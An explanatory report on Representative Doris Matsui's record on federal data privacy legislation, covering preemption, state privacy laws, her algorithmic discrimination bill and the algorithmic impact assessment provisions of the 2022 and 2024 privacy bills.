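# Doris Matsui on Federal Data Privacy Law and Algorithmic Impact Assessments

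## Doris Matsui, the Energy and Commerce Committee and the missing federal privacy law

Doris Matsui is a Democratic U.S. representative from Sacramento, California, and a senior member of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which writes the House's consumer privacy bills. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, which would govern how companies in most industries collect, use and share personal data. Committee leaders have made three major proposals for one since 2022, and the 2022 and 2024 versions included rules on algorithms. Matsui wrote none of the three, but she has sponsored a separate bill against discriminatory algorithms. Her constituents already have a strong state privacy law that a federal one could override.

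### Matsui's seat and committee posts

Matsui has represented Sacramento since 2005, when she won a special election to succeed her late husband. She was reelected in California's 7th District in November 2026 (Associated Press, *Democrat Doris Matsui wins reelection to U.S. House*, 2026). Her opponent, Mai Vang, was also a Democrat, because California sends the top two primary finishers to the November ballot whatever their party. Vang, a 41-year-old Sacramento City Council member according to CBS News (2026), had argued for generational change. Matsui was 82. The redrawn district takes in central Sacramento, Elk Grove, El Dorado Hills and Placerville. *Matsui clinches runoff spot, Vang rises in race to represent Sacramento* (2026), from the local outlet Abridged, called it "a shade more purple" than before. As of December 2026, Matsui holds the seat and is due to begin another term in January.

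Matsui's main post on the committee is ranking member (the minority party's leader) of the Subcommittee on Communications and Technology. According to her office, Democrats chose her for the post in January 2023, after two Congresses as vice chair (*Matsui Voted Ranking Member of House Energy and Commerce Subcommittee*, 2023), and re-elected her in January 2025. She also sits on the Energy subcommittee, according to *Doris Matsui*, a page on the legislator-tracking site Legisletter.

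Neither panel handles consumer privacy. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *A Resolution* (2025), which divides the committee's work for 2025 and 2026, assigns "consumer privacy and data security" to the Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade. That subcommittee also oversees the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency that would enforce most of the privacy bills. Matsui's subcommittee handles communications privacy, which concerns phone and internet carriers more than shops, apps or lenders. She once sat on the consumer protection panel, which her office listed in *Matsui Appointed to Four Critical Subcommittees* (2019). By December 2022 she had three subcommittees, and consumer protection was no longer among them, according to her office's *Committees and Caucuses*. In the current Congress, she would vote on a comprehensive privacy bill in the full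 committee, after the subcommittee has considered it.

### How a privacy bill moves

Bills on consumer data normally go to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The committee traces its founding to 1795 and describes its jurisdiction as the broadest of any authorizing committee in Congress, meaning a committee that writes laws and programs rather than annual spending bills.

A bill often begins as a discussion draft, a text that members publish to collect objections before they introduce anything. Once a member introduces the bill, it gets a number, and the chair normally sends it to the subcommittee in charge of the subject. The subcommittee holds a hearing with outside witnesses and may then hold a markup, a meeting at which members propose amendments and vote. If the bill passes there, the full committee holds its own markup, where every committee member, including Matsui, can offer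 amendments and cast a recorded vote. A majority sends the bill to the House floor, but it gets a floor vote only if House leaders schedule one. If the House passes the bill, it goes to the Senate and, if it passes there, to the president. The chair can stop the process at any point in committee by not calling the next meeting, and any bill left unfinished when the two-year Congress ends has to start again.

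The 2022 bill, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), went furthest. The committee approved it by 53 votes to 2 on July 20, 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022), but the full House never voted on it. Quinlan (2026), in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*, writes that the bill failed to advance out of committee, but the Congressional Research Service, which works for Congress, recorded the committee's approval within weeks of the vote. This matters for Matsui's record because each member had to take a side in the full committee vote.

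### Federal gaps and state laws

Federal privacy law is divided by sector. Solove (2026), in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, names three of the main statutes: HIPAA, which covers medical information held by doctors, hospitals and health insurers; FERPA, which covers student records; and GLBA, which covers banks and other financial companies. Much of modern data collection falls outside all three. HIPAA covers a clinic's notes on a patient's addiction, but generally not the same person's searches for a treatment center, which a data broker (a company that trades in information about people who are not its customers) may be able to sell. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive conduct, including when a company breaks its published privacy promises. But no federal statute gives Americans a general right to see or delete the information companies hold on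 them.

States have filled part of the gap. Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told a House subcommittee on June 3, 2026 that 22 states had enacted comprehensive privacy laws, according to Hendrix's (2026) transcript in *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*. Vermont followed on June 16, becoming the 23rd by LaCasse's count in *Vermont becomes 23rd state to enact consumer privacy law*. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) still counted 23 in November, but *Vermont Enacts Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, lists Vermont as the 24th. The difference is probably Florida, which some lists leave out because its 2023 law applies mainly to very large companies.

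Goodloe compared the 22 state laws with one in force in July 2022 and five in April 2024. This somewhat overstates the growth, because the 22 includes laws that have passed but not yet taken effect, while the earlier figures count only laws in force. The Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama laws, for example, start only in 2027. The Congressional Research Service named five states with enacted laws in August 2022. Even by that count, the number rose from five to 22 in under four years, so a federal bill now has to displace or accommodate rules in nearly half the states.

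According to Goodloe, 21 of these 22 laws share one structure, giving people the right to see, correct, delete and move their data, and to opt out of its sale, targeted advertising and some kinds of profiling. She also counted at least 30 amendments, which she thinks are making the laws less alike.

California passed its own privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in 2018, and voters strengthened it in 2020. Residents can find out what personal information a business has on them, make the business correct or delete it, and stop the business from selling or sharing it. They can also limit the use of sensitive information, such as health details or precise location. Businesses may collect and use information only for purposes a consumer would reasonably expect.

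The 2020 ballot measure also created a dedicated regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, now known as CalPrivacy. It writes the detailed regulations and enforces the law alongside the state's attorney general, whereas Vermont leaves enforcement to its attorney general alone. Under a separate state law, the Delete Act, CalPrivacy also runs the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, which lets Californians send a single deletion request to every registered data broker instead of finding and writing to each one. California also requires businesses to honor opt-out preference signals, browser settings that tell each website a person visits not to sell that person's data. CalPrivacy's *California Privacy Protection Agency Releases Letter Opposing the SECURE Data Act* (2026) lists the platform and the signals among the protections that the latest federal bill would end.

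### Preemption and the right to sue

That conflict is about preemption, which is when federal law overrides state law. A federal "floor" such as HIPAA lets states go further, so a state may protect medical records more strictly than Congress does. A federal "ceiling" bars states from exceeding federal protections, so if the federal law had no equivalent of California's deletion platform, California could no longer require data brokers to obey requests sent through the platform.

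Real bills mix the two. The Congressional Research Service says ADPPA would have overridden state laws on the subjects it covered but preserved sixteen categories of state law and several named statutes, including Illinois's law on fingerprints, face scans and other biometric data. California's attorney general and nine others still called it a ceiling, arguing that states need room to respond as technology changes.

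Businesses want a ceiling because it would give them one set of rules. At the June 2026 hearing, Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce put the cost of fragmented privacy law at as much as $1 trillion, according to Hendrix's transcript. Watts didn't say what period the figure covered, but it matches a 2022 projection by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, which covered ten years and assumed laws in all fifty states. The similarity Goodloe described is another reason to doubt the figure, because a company that complies with one of 21 near-identical laws has done much of the work of complying with the rest. A ceiling would mostly save businesses the cost of complying with the exceptions, the largest of which is California.

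Enforcement has divided Congress nearly as much. A private right of action lets individuals sue a company that breaks the law, without waiting for a government agency to act. For example, a woman whose pregnancy app sold her data without consent could sue the app's maker even if the FTC did not pursue the case. Supporters think agencies are too small to police every company, and opponents fear a flood of lawsuits over technical errors. As a compromise, ADPPA would have let people sue starting two years after enactment, and only after notifying the FTC or their state attorney general. Most states have been more cautious. Vermont's law has no such right, and California's covers only victims of data breaches.

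### Discrimination and impact assessments

The algorithm provisions depend on disparate impact, an idea from civil rights law. It means a practice's unequal effect on a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose a company's hiring software marks down applicants with gaps in their work history. It may reject more women than men, since more women leave work to care for children, even though nobody programmed it to consider sex. A law that bans only intentional discrimination would probably not cover this.

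An algorithmic impact assessment is a company's written study of what an automated system does, what data it uses, whom it could harm and how the company reduces that harm. The employer in the example would have to compare the software's rejection rates for women and men, explain the difference and record what it changed. ADPPA required each "large data holder", a company above the bill's revenue and data-volume thresholds, to write an assessment and send it to the FTC. The bills use the term "covered algorithm" for the automated systems subject to their algorithm rules.

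Rules on automated decisions fit in a privacy bill because those decisions depend on personal data. A company gathers records of what people buy, where they go and what they owe. Software turns the records into a score or a prediction, and the company uses the result to decide what to charge someone or whether to hire them. At the June 2026 hearing, Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, said that gig work platforms use nurses' personal financial data to set individual pay, and offer lower wages to those who seem most in need of work. Congress could restrict that practice by limiting what data a platform may collect or what it may do with the data. One law can do both, with the same definition of personal data and the same agency in charge.

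Ordinary privacy rights would not be enough here. A nurse who asks for her file can see the data the platform holds on her, but not whether it pays Black nurses less than white nurses. That pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of people, and usually only the platform has the records to do so. This is the best argument for impact assessments, and it holds even if algorithms rarely discriminate, because the assessments will show that too if companies do them honestly.

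State legislatures have made the same connection, in a milder form. Vermont's new law includes a right to question certain uses of profiling, according to Mayer Brown, and requires data protection impact assessments, according to LaCasse. But a privacy law governs an algorithm only through the personal data it covers, so exempting a type of company or data can also exempt the algorithm.

### The bills

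None of these bills had become law by December 2026. In September Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, told Quinlan that the chance of a comprehensive law passing before the end of the year was "vanishingly small".

- **2021:** Matsui introduces the Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act, her own bill on discriminatory algorithms.
- **2022:** Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat who then chaired the committee, and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, its senior Republican, sponsor ADPPA (H.R. 8152). The committee approves it in July.
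- **2023:** Matsui reintroduces her bill in the new Congress.
- **2024:** McMorris Rodgers, by now the committee's chair, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, release the American Privacy Rights Act (APRA) as a draft in April.
- **2026:** John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduces the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413) in April. The Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade subcommittee holds a hearing on it on June 3.

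## Matsui's bill against discriminatory algorithms and the case for AI accountability

Matsui's Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act would ban discrimination by the software that online platforms use to choose what people see. She announced it with Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, on May 27, 2021, and introduced it the next day, according to House records. The two reintroduced it on July 13, 2023. Matsui does not appear to have introduced it again in 2025 or 2026.

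Neither version got a committee vote. Congress Docket's *Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act* (2021) lists no action on the first version after its referral to the consumer protection subcommittee on May 31, 2021. That version stalled even though Democrats controlled the House. The 2023 version had 13 cosponsors, all Democrats, according to ProPublica's *Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act* (2023). It went to the Subcommittee on Communications and Technology, where Matsui was already the senior Democrat. But Republicans held the majority by then, so she could not schedule a hearing or a vote herself.

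### What platforms would have to do

The U.S. House of Representatives' text of the *Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act* (2021) covers commercial websites, services and apps that provide a community forum for user content. The U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Justice and Online Platform Transparency Act* (2023) is the same in substance. Facebook, YouTube and Reddit clearly qualify. An online shop might too, since the bill counts customer reviews as user content. The bill doesn't cover a bank's lending model, an employer's hiring software or an app that sets nurses' pay from their financial data, unless the company also runs a forum.

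The Congressional Research Service's *Social Media Algorithms* (July 2023) notes that some scholars and policymakers prefer instead to focus on outcomes such as disparate impact, whatever technology causes them.

The central rule bars platforms from using personal data or design features, including algorithms, in ways that discriminate when offering housing, jobs, credit, insurance, healthcare or education. A similar rule protects access to "public accommodations", a civil rights term for businesses open to the public, such as hotels and restaurants. The bill extends the term to any company that sells goods or services to the public online. Both rules cover race, sex, religion, disability and several other characteristics. They don't cover age, although Matsui's office listed it in a summary of the bill. The bill also bans platforms from using personal data to deceive or intimidate voters,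 for example by lying about the date of an election.

The voting rule applies only to intentional conduct. The two discrimination rules don't mention intent, so courts would have to decide whether they cover disparate impact. Courts would probably decide that they do, because the bill bars a platform from making an opportunity "unavailable" on the basis of race, and in 2015 the Supreme Court read similar words in the Fair Housing Act to cover disparate impact. Platforms could still test their own systems for bias and aim job or scholarship ads at underrepresented groups.

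A separate standard requires every algorithm to be "safe and effective", terms it defines narrowly. An algorithm is safe if the platform's own assessment finds no disparate outcome, or if the platform shows that any disparate outcome serves a compelling, non-discriminatory interest that no less discriminatory method would satisfy. Matsui's office described this as a ban on automated processes that "harm users", which is too broad, because software that steered teenagers toward extreme diet videos would count as safe if it treated every protected group alike. "Effective" means only that the platform took reasonable steps to make the algorithm do what the platform wants, so a feed designed to keep people scrolling would qualify.

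Users would get a plain-language notice of what personal data each type of algorithm uses, how the platform collects it and how the algorithm weighs it. The notice would have to appear in every language the platform operates in, and the FTC would decide which types of algorithm need one.

The platform would also keep a more detailed record than the notice, and would retain it for five years. The record would describe the data and the weighting, how engineers built and trained the system, and how they tested it for accuracy and bias. It could not contain information that identifies individuals. The platform would give the record to the FTC on request, but the bill gives nobody else a right to see it.

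The content moderation reports, by contrast, would be public, and anyone could download the figures. Each year a platform would publish how many posts it removed, labeled or restricted, under which policies, and whether software or people made the decisions. It would also report how often users won their appeals and how many decisions followed a government request. Platforms that target ads with personal data would also keep a searchable public library of those ads, with copies going back two years. A senior executive would have to certify the notices, the reports and the library under oath every year.

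The bill also requires the FTC to write rules on data portability. A platform would have to give users the personal data it holds on them in a table they could take to a competitor.

The interagency task force, made up of thirteen agencies and led by the FTC and the Justice Department, would study discriminatory uses of personal data, including worker surveillance, hiring software, predictions about college applicants and automated exam proctoring. It would report to Congress within 180 days of enactment and every two years after that. The task force would put no duties on companies, and its study is the bill's only provision for systems outside the bill's definition of a platform.

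Who could take a platform to court depends on which rule it broke:

| Part of the bill | FTC and state attorneys general | Justice Department | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on discrimination and voter deception by platforms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety and effectiveness standard | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ban on discrimination by advertisers and other users | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notices, records, reports, ad library and data portability | Yes | No | No |

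A person who won a lawsuit could receive the greater of $2,500 or actual damages, and the court could add punitive damages and legal fees. Platforms could not use their terms of service to force these disputes into private arbitration. The bill has no preemption clause.

### Keeping records and measuring harm

Matsui's main example of discrimination was housing advertising. In *Matsui, Markey Introduce Legislation to Combat Harmful Algorithms* (2021), her office wrote that platforms had delivered housing ads in ways that resulted in racial discrimination. The office gave no source, but in June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's owner, over its delivery of housing ads, and Meta agreed in a settlement to change its system.

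Suppose a landlord pays to advertise an apartment to everyone in Sacramento. The platform's software predicts who is likely to click and favors those people, so the ad reaches 30% of white users and 10% of Black users. The landlord didn't ask for this, and the software has no data labeled "race".

A duty to keep records would give the FTC a description of how the software works. An investigator would learn that it uses ZIP codes and past clicks, and might suspect that ZIP codes are serving as a proxy for race. But the records would include the 30% and 10% figures only if the platform had measured them. A platform that had never tested for racial bias could meet the duty by truthfully recording that it hadn't.

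A duty to assess impact would make the platform calculate the two rates. Matsui's bill includes such a duty. It requires platforms other than small businesses to assess whether their algorithms produce disparate outcomes in housing, education, employment, insurance, credit or public accommodations. The duty is easy to miss because it is in the section on records, and her office's summary mentioned only the records, but Hendrix (2021) noted it in *Senator Markey and Representative Matsui propose Algorithmic Justice and Online Transparency Act*. In the Sacramento case, the platform would have to record the gap, and the safety standard would then require it to justify or remove the gap.

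This is still a limited impact assessment. The bill doesn't specify how often a platform must repeat it, how to measure disparities or how to determine users' race, and it requires no outside auditor. A platform also only has to give the FTC its results on request, whereas ADPPA would have required large companies to submit theirs. Most seriously, the safety standard depends on the platform's own assessment, so a platform could pass the legal test because it measured poorly.

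The ad library would help outsiders only a little. It would show which audience the landlord chose and any audience data the platform gave the landlord, so the public would see a racial breakdown only if the landlord had received one. A Black renter could sue over the ad, but she would first have to learn that it existed, because the platform never showed it to her.

### Arguments for and against the bill

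Matsui introduced the bill a year after the murder of George Floyd, during what she called "a reckoning on racial justice and discrimination". She argued that biases in some algorithms were "perpetuating inequalities and barriers to access". Her office also argued that algorithms work as "black boxes", so the public can't tell whether companies follow their own policies. It pointed out that people learned only through media investigations that Facebook was still recommending political groups before the 2020 election after promising to stop.

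Thirteen advocacy groups endorsed the bill, according to the Office of Senator Edward Markey (2021). James Steyer of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, said that companies test other products before selling them, while algorithms are "never assessed for safety or effectiveness". The bill would only partly fix this, because it doesn't require platforms to finish their assessments before launch. Sara Collins of Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, praised the bill for allowing private lawsuits, because enforcement would then not depend on government alone.

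That matters because the FTC might not have the staff. In Hendrix (2021), *Evaluating the Algorithmic Justice & Online Transparency Act*, Carmen Scurato of Free Press Action, a media advocacy group that had pressed for the bill, agreed that the agency would need more resources. The bill funds only the task force. Scurato also said that the bill was "not explicitly a privacy bill" but contained many of the same protections, which is a fair description. The bill has notice and portability rules, but unlike California's law, it gives people no right to delete their data or stop its sale.

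The most useful criticism came from Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future. In the group's *Sen. Ed Markey (D-MA)’s new bill on data harvesting and algorithmic discrimination* (2021), Greer welcomed the bill but worried about letting government decide which moderation rules are "fair, accurate, and unbiased". The House bill doesn't contain that phrase. It requires platforms to disclose their moderation practices but doesn't call for the FTC to approve them.

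Greer's worry still has some basis. A social network offers a service to the public online, so it is probably a public accommodation under the bill's definition. If its software removed posts by Black users more often than posts by white users, the network might have to justify the difference to a regulator or a court. Supporters would presumably welcome that, but it would give the government some say over moderation.

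Greer also feared that the rules would burden small platforms and so entrench the largest ones. The bill exempts small businesses from the bias assessment, the moderation reports and the ad library. But to qualify, a company must have under $25 million in revenue, fewer than 50 workers and data on fewer than 100,000 people, households or devices, and must earn no more than half its revenue from transferring personal data. A hobby forum with five employees and 150,000 registered users would exceed the data limit and have to file the same reports as Facebook. Raising that limit would mostly solve this problem.

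Greer praised the bill mainly for targeting algorithmic discrimination and data harvesting, but also for leaving Section 230 alone. Section 230 is the 1996 law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Matsui later credited it with "vital protections" for the early internet, while acknowledging its negative effects, in her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2024) at a July 9 hearing. A drawback of leaving Section 230 alone is that a platform sued under Matsui's bill could still raise it as a defense.

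It may also have spared the bill a fight with the technology industry. A week after the bill was introduced, Scurato had seen no industry response. That October, groups backed by tech companies quickly opposed Frank Pallone's Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act, according to Axios' *Congress vs. "the algorithm"* (2021). Pallone's bill was a more serious threat because it would have cut back platforms' legal protections and he chaired the committee.

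Companies have since objected to other algorithm bills on free-speech grounds. AZ Luminaria, an Arizona news outlet, reported that companies responded to a 2025 bill from Senators Mark Kelly and John Curtis by warning that pressure to change algorithms makes them favor some political viewpoints over others. This objection is weak against a rule on who sees an apartment ad, because the ad expresses no political view. It would apply more to Matsui's bill if regulators used the public accommodation rule on ordinary posts.

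### Matsui's later statements and other AI bills

The 2021 bill ties AI accountability to personal data. Its official title begins with a ban on "the discriminatory use of personal information by online platforms". Matsui's later statements connect the two less closely. When she reintroduced the bill in July 2023, she accused platforms of "making conscious efforts" to spread harmful content through their algorithms, according to Next TV's *Bill Banning Algorithmic Discrimination Reintroduced*. The bill would make platforms explain how they amplify content, but it would not stop them from amplifying harmful posts unless they discriminated or deceived voters.

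On November 14, 2023, Matsui's subcommittee held a hearing on AI in communications. In her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2023), she praised President Biden's executive order on AI, partly for addressing "algorithmic discrimination through best practices and training". She did not mention personal data, but she called for "broad, horizontal rules of the road", meaning rules that apply to AI across industries. These would cover the banks and employers that her own bill leaves out.

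She made a different case at another AI hearing on June 4, 2025. Her *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (2025) called for "common sense guardrails for responsible and safe AI", arguing that AI companies would suffer if consumers stopped trusting the technology. In 2021 she had argued mainly on grounds of racial justice. The 2025 argument may appeal more to Republicans, but it gives less reason to check algorithms for discrimination that consumers never notice. This statement did not mention privacy either.

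Her recent bills also cover data and AI separately. On July 24, 2026, she and three other members reintroduced the Enhancing K-12 Cybersecurity Act, which would help schools protect student data from hackers, according to her office's *Matsui Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Strengthen Cybersecurity in K-12 Schools* (2026). She introduced the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal President Trump's executive order against state AI laws, according to Quiver's *Matsui and Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Repeal Trump Administration's AI Moratorium*.

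Other Democrats now lead on algorithmic discrimination. Representative Yvette Clarke of New York introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act on September 19, 2025, to make companies more accountable for AI decisions in areas such as housing, employment and credit (Office of Congresswoman Yvette Clarke, 2025). The *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* does not list Matsui among its original cosponsors (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

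Markey has moved on to a broader bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which he reintroduced on December 2, 2025. His partner in the House this time was Clarke, according to the Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal, Markey, Clarke, Lee Reintroduce AI Civil Rights Act* (2025). The new bill would require independent audits for discrimination and let people appeal an AI decision to a human, according to GBH (2025). Matsui's bill includes neither provision, and she does not appear to have commented publicly on Markey's.

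## How the 2022 and 2024 privacy bills would have assessed algorithms

ADPPA's algorithm rules would have applied to far more companies than Matsui's bill. Section 207 of ADPPA would have banned the use of personal data to discriminate. It would also have required the largest companies to assess the impact of their algorithms every year, and companies of any size to evaluate new algorithms before launch. The committee approved these rules in July 2022, with two California Democrats, neither of them Matsui, voting against. APRA included them again in April 2024, but committee leaders deleted them that June, a week before a planned vote.

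### The ban on discrimination

The *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2022) would have barred companies from collecting, using or sharing personal data in a way that discriminates in goods or services based on race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability. The ban didn't cover age, and it didn't name sexual orientation or gender identity. The ACLU (2022), a civil liberties group, argued that a 2020 Supreme Court ruling required "sex" to include both, but it still wanted Congress to name them.

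The ban didn't mention disparate impact, but like Matsui's bill, it used the word "unavailable", which the ACLU expected courts to read as covering disparate impact. The ACLU still asked the committee to add the term "disparate impact" because past Supreme Court rulings on the question had been divided, but the committee didn't add it.

Companies could still use data on race or sex to test their own systems for unlawful discrimination or to diversify a pool of applicants, participants or customers. For example, a job site could advertise engineering posts to women. Private clubs were exempt.

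Brody (2022), in *Statement of David Brody*, told a House hearing that existing federal law let online businesses charge women more or refuse to sell to Christians, and that the ban would change this. Brody represented the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a racial justice group.

### The yearly impact assessment

Only a large data holder would have owed a yearly assessment. To count as one, a company had to meet three tests in the most recent calendar year:

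- It had revenue of at least $250 million.
- It handled data on more than 5 million people or devices, not counting data used only to process payments.
- It handled sensitive data, such as health details, income, race or precise location, on more than 200,000 people or devices.

Email addresses, phone numbers and log-in details alone could not make a company a large data holder.

The duty applied when such a company used a covered algorithm in a way that posed "a consequential risk of harm", which the bill did not define. A covered algorithm was one that used machine learning, or a technique at least as complex, to make a decision about people's data or help a person make one. That included software that ranks or recommends things. A simple rule, such as rejecting every applicant with a two-year gap in employment, might not have counted, even if it did more harm than a sophisticated model.

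Companies would have had to complete their first assessment within two years of enactment, and another every year after that. The FTC would also have had two years to publish its guidance, so companies might have had to finish their first assessments without it.

Each assessment had to describe how the company designed the algorithm, what it was for, what data went into it (including training data) and what came out. The company also had to judge whether the algorithm was necessary and proportionate to its purpose. Finally, it had to describe the steps it had taken or would take to reduce potential harms. The bill listed several kinds:

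- harm to people under 17
- harm in advertising or access to housing, education, jobs, healthcare, insurance or credit
- harm in access to public accommodations
- disparate impact by race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability
- disparate impact by political party registration

The company would have had to send the assessment to the FTC within 30 days of finishing it, and to Congress on request. The public would have had no right to see it. The company could have published a summary, leaving out trade secrets.

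The FTC could have used information from an assessment only to enforce ADPPA and consent orders, which are binding settlements with companies. But section 207 would have required the FTC to send evidence of discriminatory data use to other federal agencies. It's unclear whether the FTC could have sent the agency that enforces employment law an assessment that revealed biased hiring.

Companies did not have to use an outside auditor. An earlier draft had called on them to use an "external, independent auditor or researcher", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2022). Two days before the committee vote, the ACLU still described this as a duty to use one "when possible". The committee approved a version without this provision.

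### The evaluation before launch

The second kind of check had no size threshold. Before deploying a covered algorithm that it had knowingly developed to help make a "consequential decision", another undefined term, any company would have had to evaluate the algorithm's design, structure and inputs, including the training data, to reduce the risk of the same harms. It would then have had 30 days to send the evaluation to the FTC. The bill's small-business exemptions didn't cover this duty.

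An evaluation of this kind can catch some problems early. If a company trains hiring software on ten years of decisions by managers who favored men, an engineer can see the risk before anyone applies. But the evaluation can't show whom the software actually rejects, and the bill didn't require the company to repeat it.

### A job-matching platform and its smaller competitor

Suppose a job-matching platform has $400 million in revenue, profiles of 12 million job seekers and salary histories for 3 million of them. It is a large data holder because salary histories reveal income and so count as sensitive data. Its software scores applications and forwards the best ones to employers.

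In one year the platform receives 600,000 applications from men and forwards 180,000, or 30%. It receives 400,000 from women and forwards 84,000, or 21%. At the men's rate, it would forward 120,000 applications from women, 36,000 more than it does. Much of this difference arises because the software marks down gaps in work history.

If ADPPA had become law on January 1, 2023, the platform would have owed its first assessment by January 1, 2025. If it finished on December 1, 2024, it would have had until December 31 to file with the FTC. The filing might have looked like this:

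| Required item | What the platform might write |
|---|---|
| Design process and methods | Engineers trained a model on five years of employers' hiring decisions |
| Purpose and proposed uses | To find the strongest applicants for each job |
| Data | Résumés, salary histories and locations, plus the past hiring decisions |
| Outputs | A score from 0 to 100 for each application |
| Necessity and proportionality | Why employers need a score, and why it should depend on salary history |
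| Steps to reduce harm | Engineers will stop the model from penalizing gaps in work history |

The 30% and 21% figures are missing, and the bill did not clearly require them. It required a description of what the company was doing about disparate impact, not a measurement of that impact. A careful company would calculate the rates first to find out whether it had a problem, but a careless one could write only that it had removed gender from the data. Matsui's bill is better on this point because it makes platforms look for such gaps. *Automated Systems and Discrimination*, from the privacy newsletter The Nexus of Privacy, likewise criticized ADPPA for having no requirement for "even measuring the impact".

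A competitor with $60 million in revenue and 2 million profiles would not have had to do a yearly assessment, even if its software forwarded women at half the rate it forwarded men. The ban on discrimination would still have applied, and the company would have had to evaluate any new scoring model before launch and file the result. Because its revenue was above the bill's $41 million limit for small businesses, it would also have had to weigh the benefits of its data practices against the risks to privacy in a general assessment every two years. It would not have had to send that assessment to the FTC.

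An employer of any size would have had no duties under section 207 for screening its own applicants. The bill excluded data that employers collect from applicants solely for hiring, and it covered only algorithms that dealt with covered data. HR Policy Association's *House Panel Passes Data Privacy Bill* (2022), written for large employers, nonetheless described the assessments as covering algorithms that screen job applicants. The ACLU correctly concluded that employers' own screening was exempt, but thought it unclear whether the bill covered companies that sell hiring software.

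This gap matters more for the assessments than for the ban, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act already forbids most employers to discriminate, including through disparate impact, but doesn't require them to study their software. The AI Civil Rights Act of December 2025 explicitly covers employment, including hiring, pay, promotion and termination.

### Civil rights groups and critics

Many civil rights groups backed the bill. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Letter to House Energy and Commerce Committee* (2022), from a coalition of more than 230 organizations, called ADPPA "the best opportunity" for a strong law on privacy and civil rights. The coalition argued that its civil rights provisions went further than any state privacy law, including California's. That August, 48 public interest groups called the bill a "meaningful compromise" in a letter to House Speaker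 Nancy Pelosi, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The supporters had good evidence that companies needed to check their systems. Brody pointed to an Amazon hiring algorithm that penalized résumés containing the word "women's" and ranked graduates of two women's colleges lower. He also cited a Berkeley study that found biased loan pricing cost Black and Latino borrowers $250 million to $500 million a year. Amazon's case suggests that an evaluation before launch could work, since testing the software on pairs of nearly identical résumés would probably have revealed the problem.

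But Brody was describing an earlier draft. He expected the assessments to "explicitly test for disparate impacts", and the approved text was weaker than that.

The harshest criticism came from The Nexus of Privacy's *ADPPA's algorithmic impact assessments are too weak to protect civil rights*. It quoted the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who has written that relying on companies' good faith shifts regulation "from enforcement to encouragement". Its main example was Facebook, which repeatedly broke its promises to stop discriminatory housing ads. A company with that record could write a reassuring assessment every year, and people outside the FTC and Congress might never read it.

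The newsletter called for restoring the auditor requirement, as did the Leadership Conference, even though it supported the bill. The old wording would have helped less than they hoped, because a company could have avoided an audit by arguing that one wasn't possible. A firm requirement would have helped more, especially if auditors had to publish the software's acceptance rate for each group.

The newsletter also objected that ADPPA exempted government contractors and other service providers, which handle data on someone else's behalf. This seems to conflict with the approved text, under which service providers counted as large data holders if they met the thresholds.

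The ACLU called the assessments "a critical step forward" but found problems with their enforcement. Individuals could have sued over discrimination, but not over a missing assessment or a company's failure to follow its own plan. They would have had to wait about two and a half years after enactment to sue, because the law would have taken effect after 180 days and the right to sue would have begun two years later. In the example, a woman could eventually have sued the platform for ranking her unfairly, but she would have had no right to the document that might explain her ranking.

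The ACLU also pointed out that the bill mostly left out banks, because the FTC doesn't regulate them. This gap is odd because the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's report on the bill, *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022), used home loans to show how data can disadvantage people of color. The bill would have covered mortgage companies that aren't banks, but not banks using the same software.

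The bill's supporters were right overall, though its critics were right about the assessments. The ban would have filled gaps in civil rights law, and individuals could eventually have enforced it. The assessments would mostly have given the FTC leads, and only if companies were candid and the agency had enough staff to read them.

### Industry's objections

Business groups mainly objected that the duties were too broad. In June 2022 Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, told the committee that the definition of an algorithm covered "virtually any decision that involves modern workplace technology". The association also wanted companies to hand over assessments only when the authorities had cause to suspect a violation.

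The approved text was somewhat narrower, but in a September letter Business Roundtable (2022) asked Congress to go further and make section 207 advisory. Failing that, it wanted the rules to cover only high-risk uses and exclude decisions that involve humans. It also asked Congress to define "consequential risk" and "consequential decision".

The request for definitions was fair, because a retailer couldn't have known from the bill whether software that chooses which customers get a discount posed a consequential risk. The bill partly addressed the wider complaint by letting the FTC exempt low-risk algorithms and letting a company limit its assessment to the parts of an algorithm that might contribute to harm.

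The other two requests would have left the rules with little effect. If section 207 had exempted decisions with human involvement, the job platform could have avoided it by having a recruiter click "approve" on every list the software produced. If companies had been required to file assessments only when an agency already suspected them, the FTC would have seen few, because usually only the company has the data that could raise suspicion.

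Some also worried about the effect on small companies. The Nexus of Privacy called this "clearly nonsense", because only companies with at least $250 million in revenue would have had to do an assessment. That is true of the yearly assessments, but even a five-person startup would have had to do the evaluation before launch.

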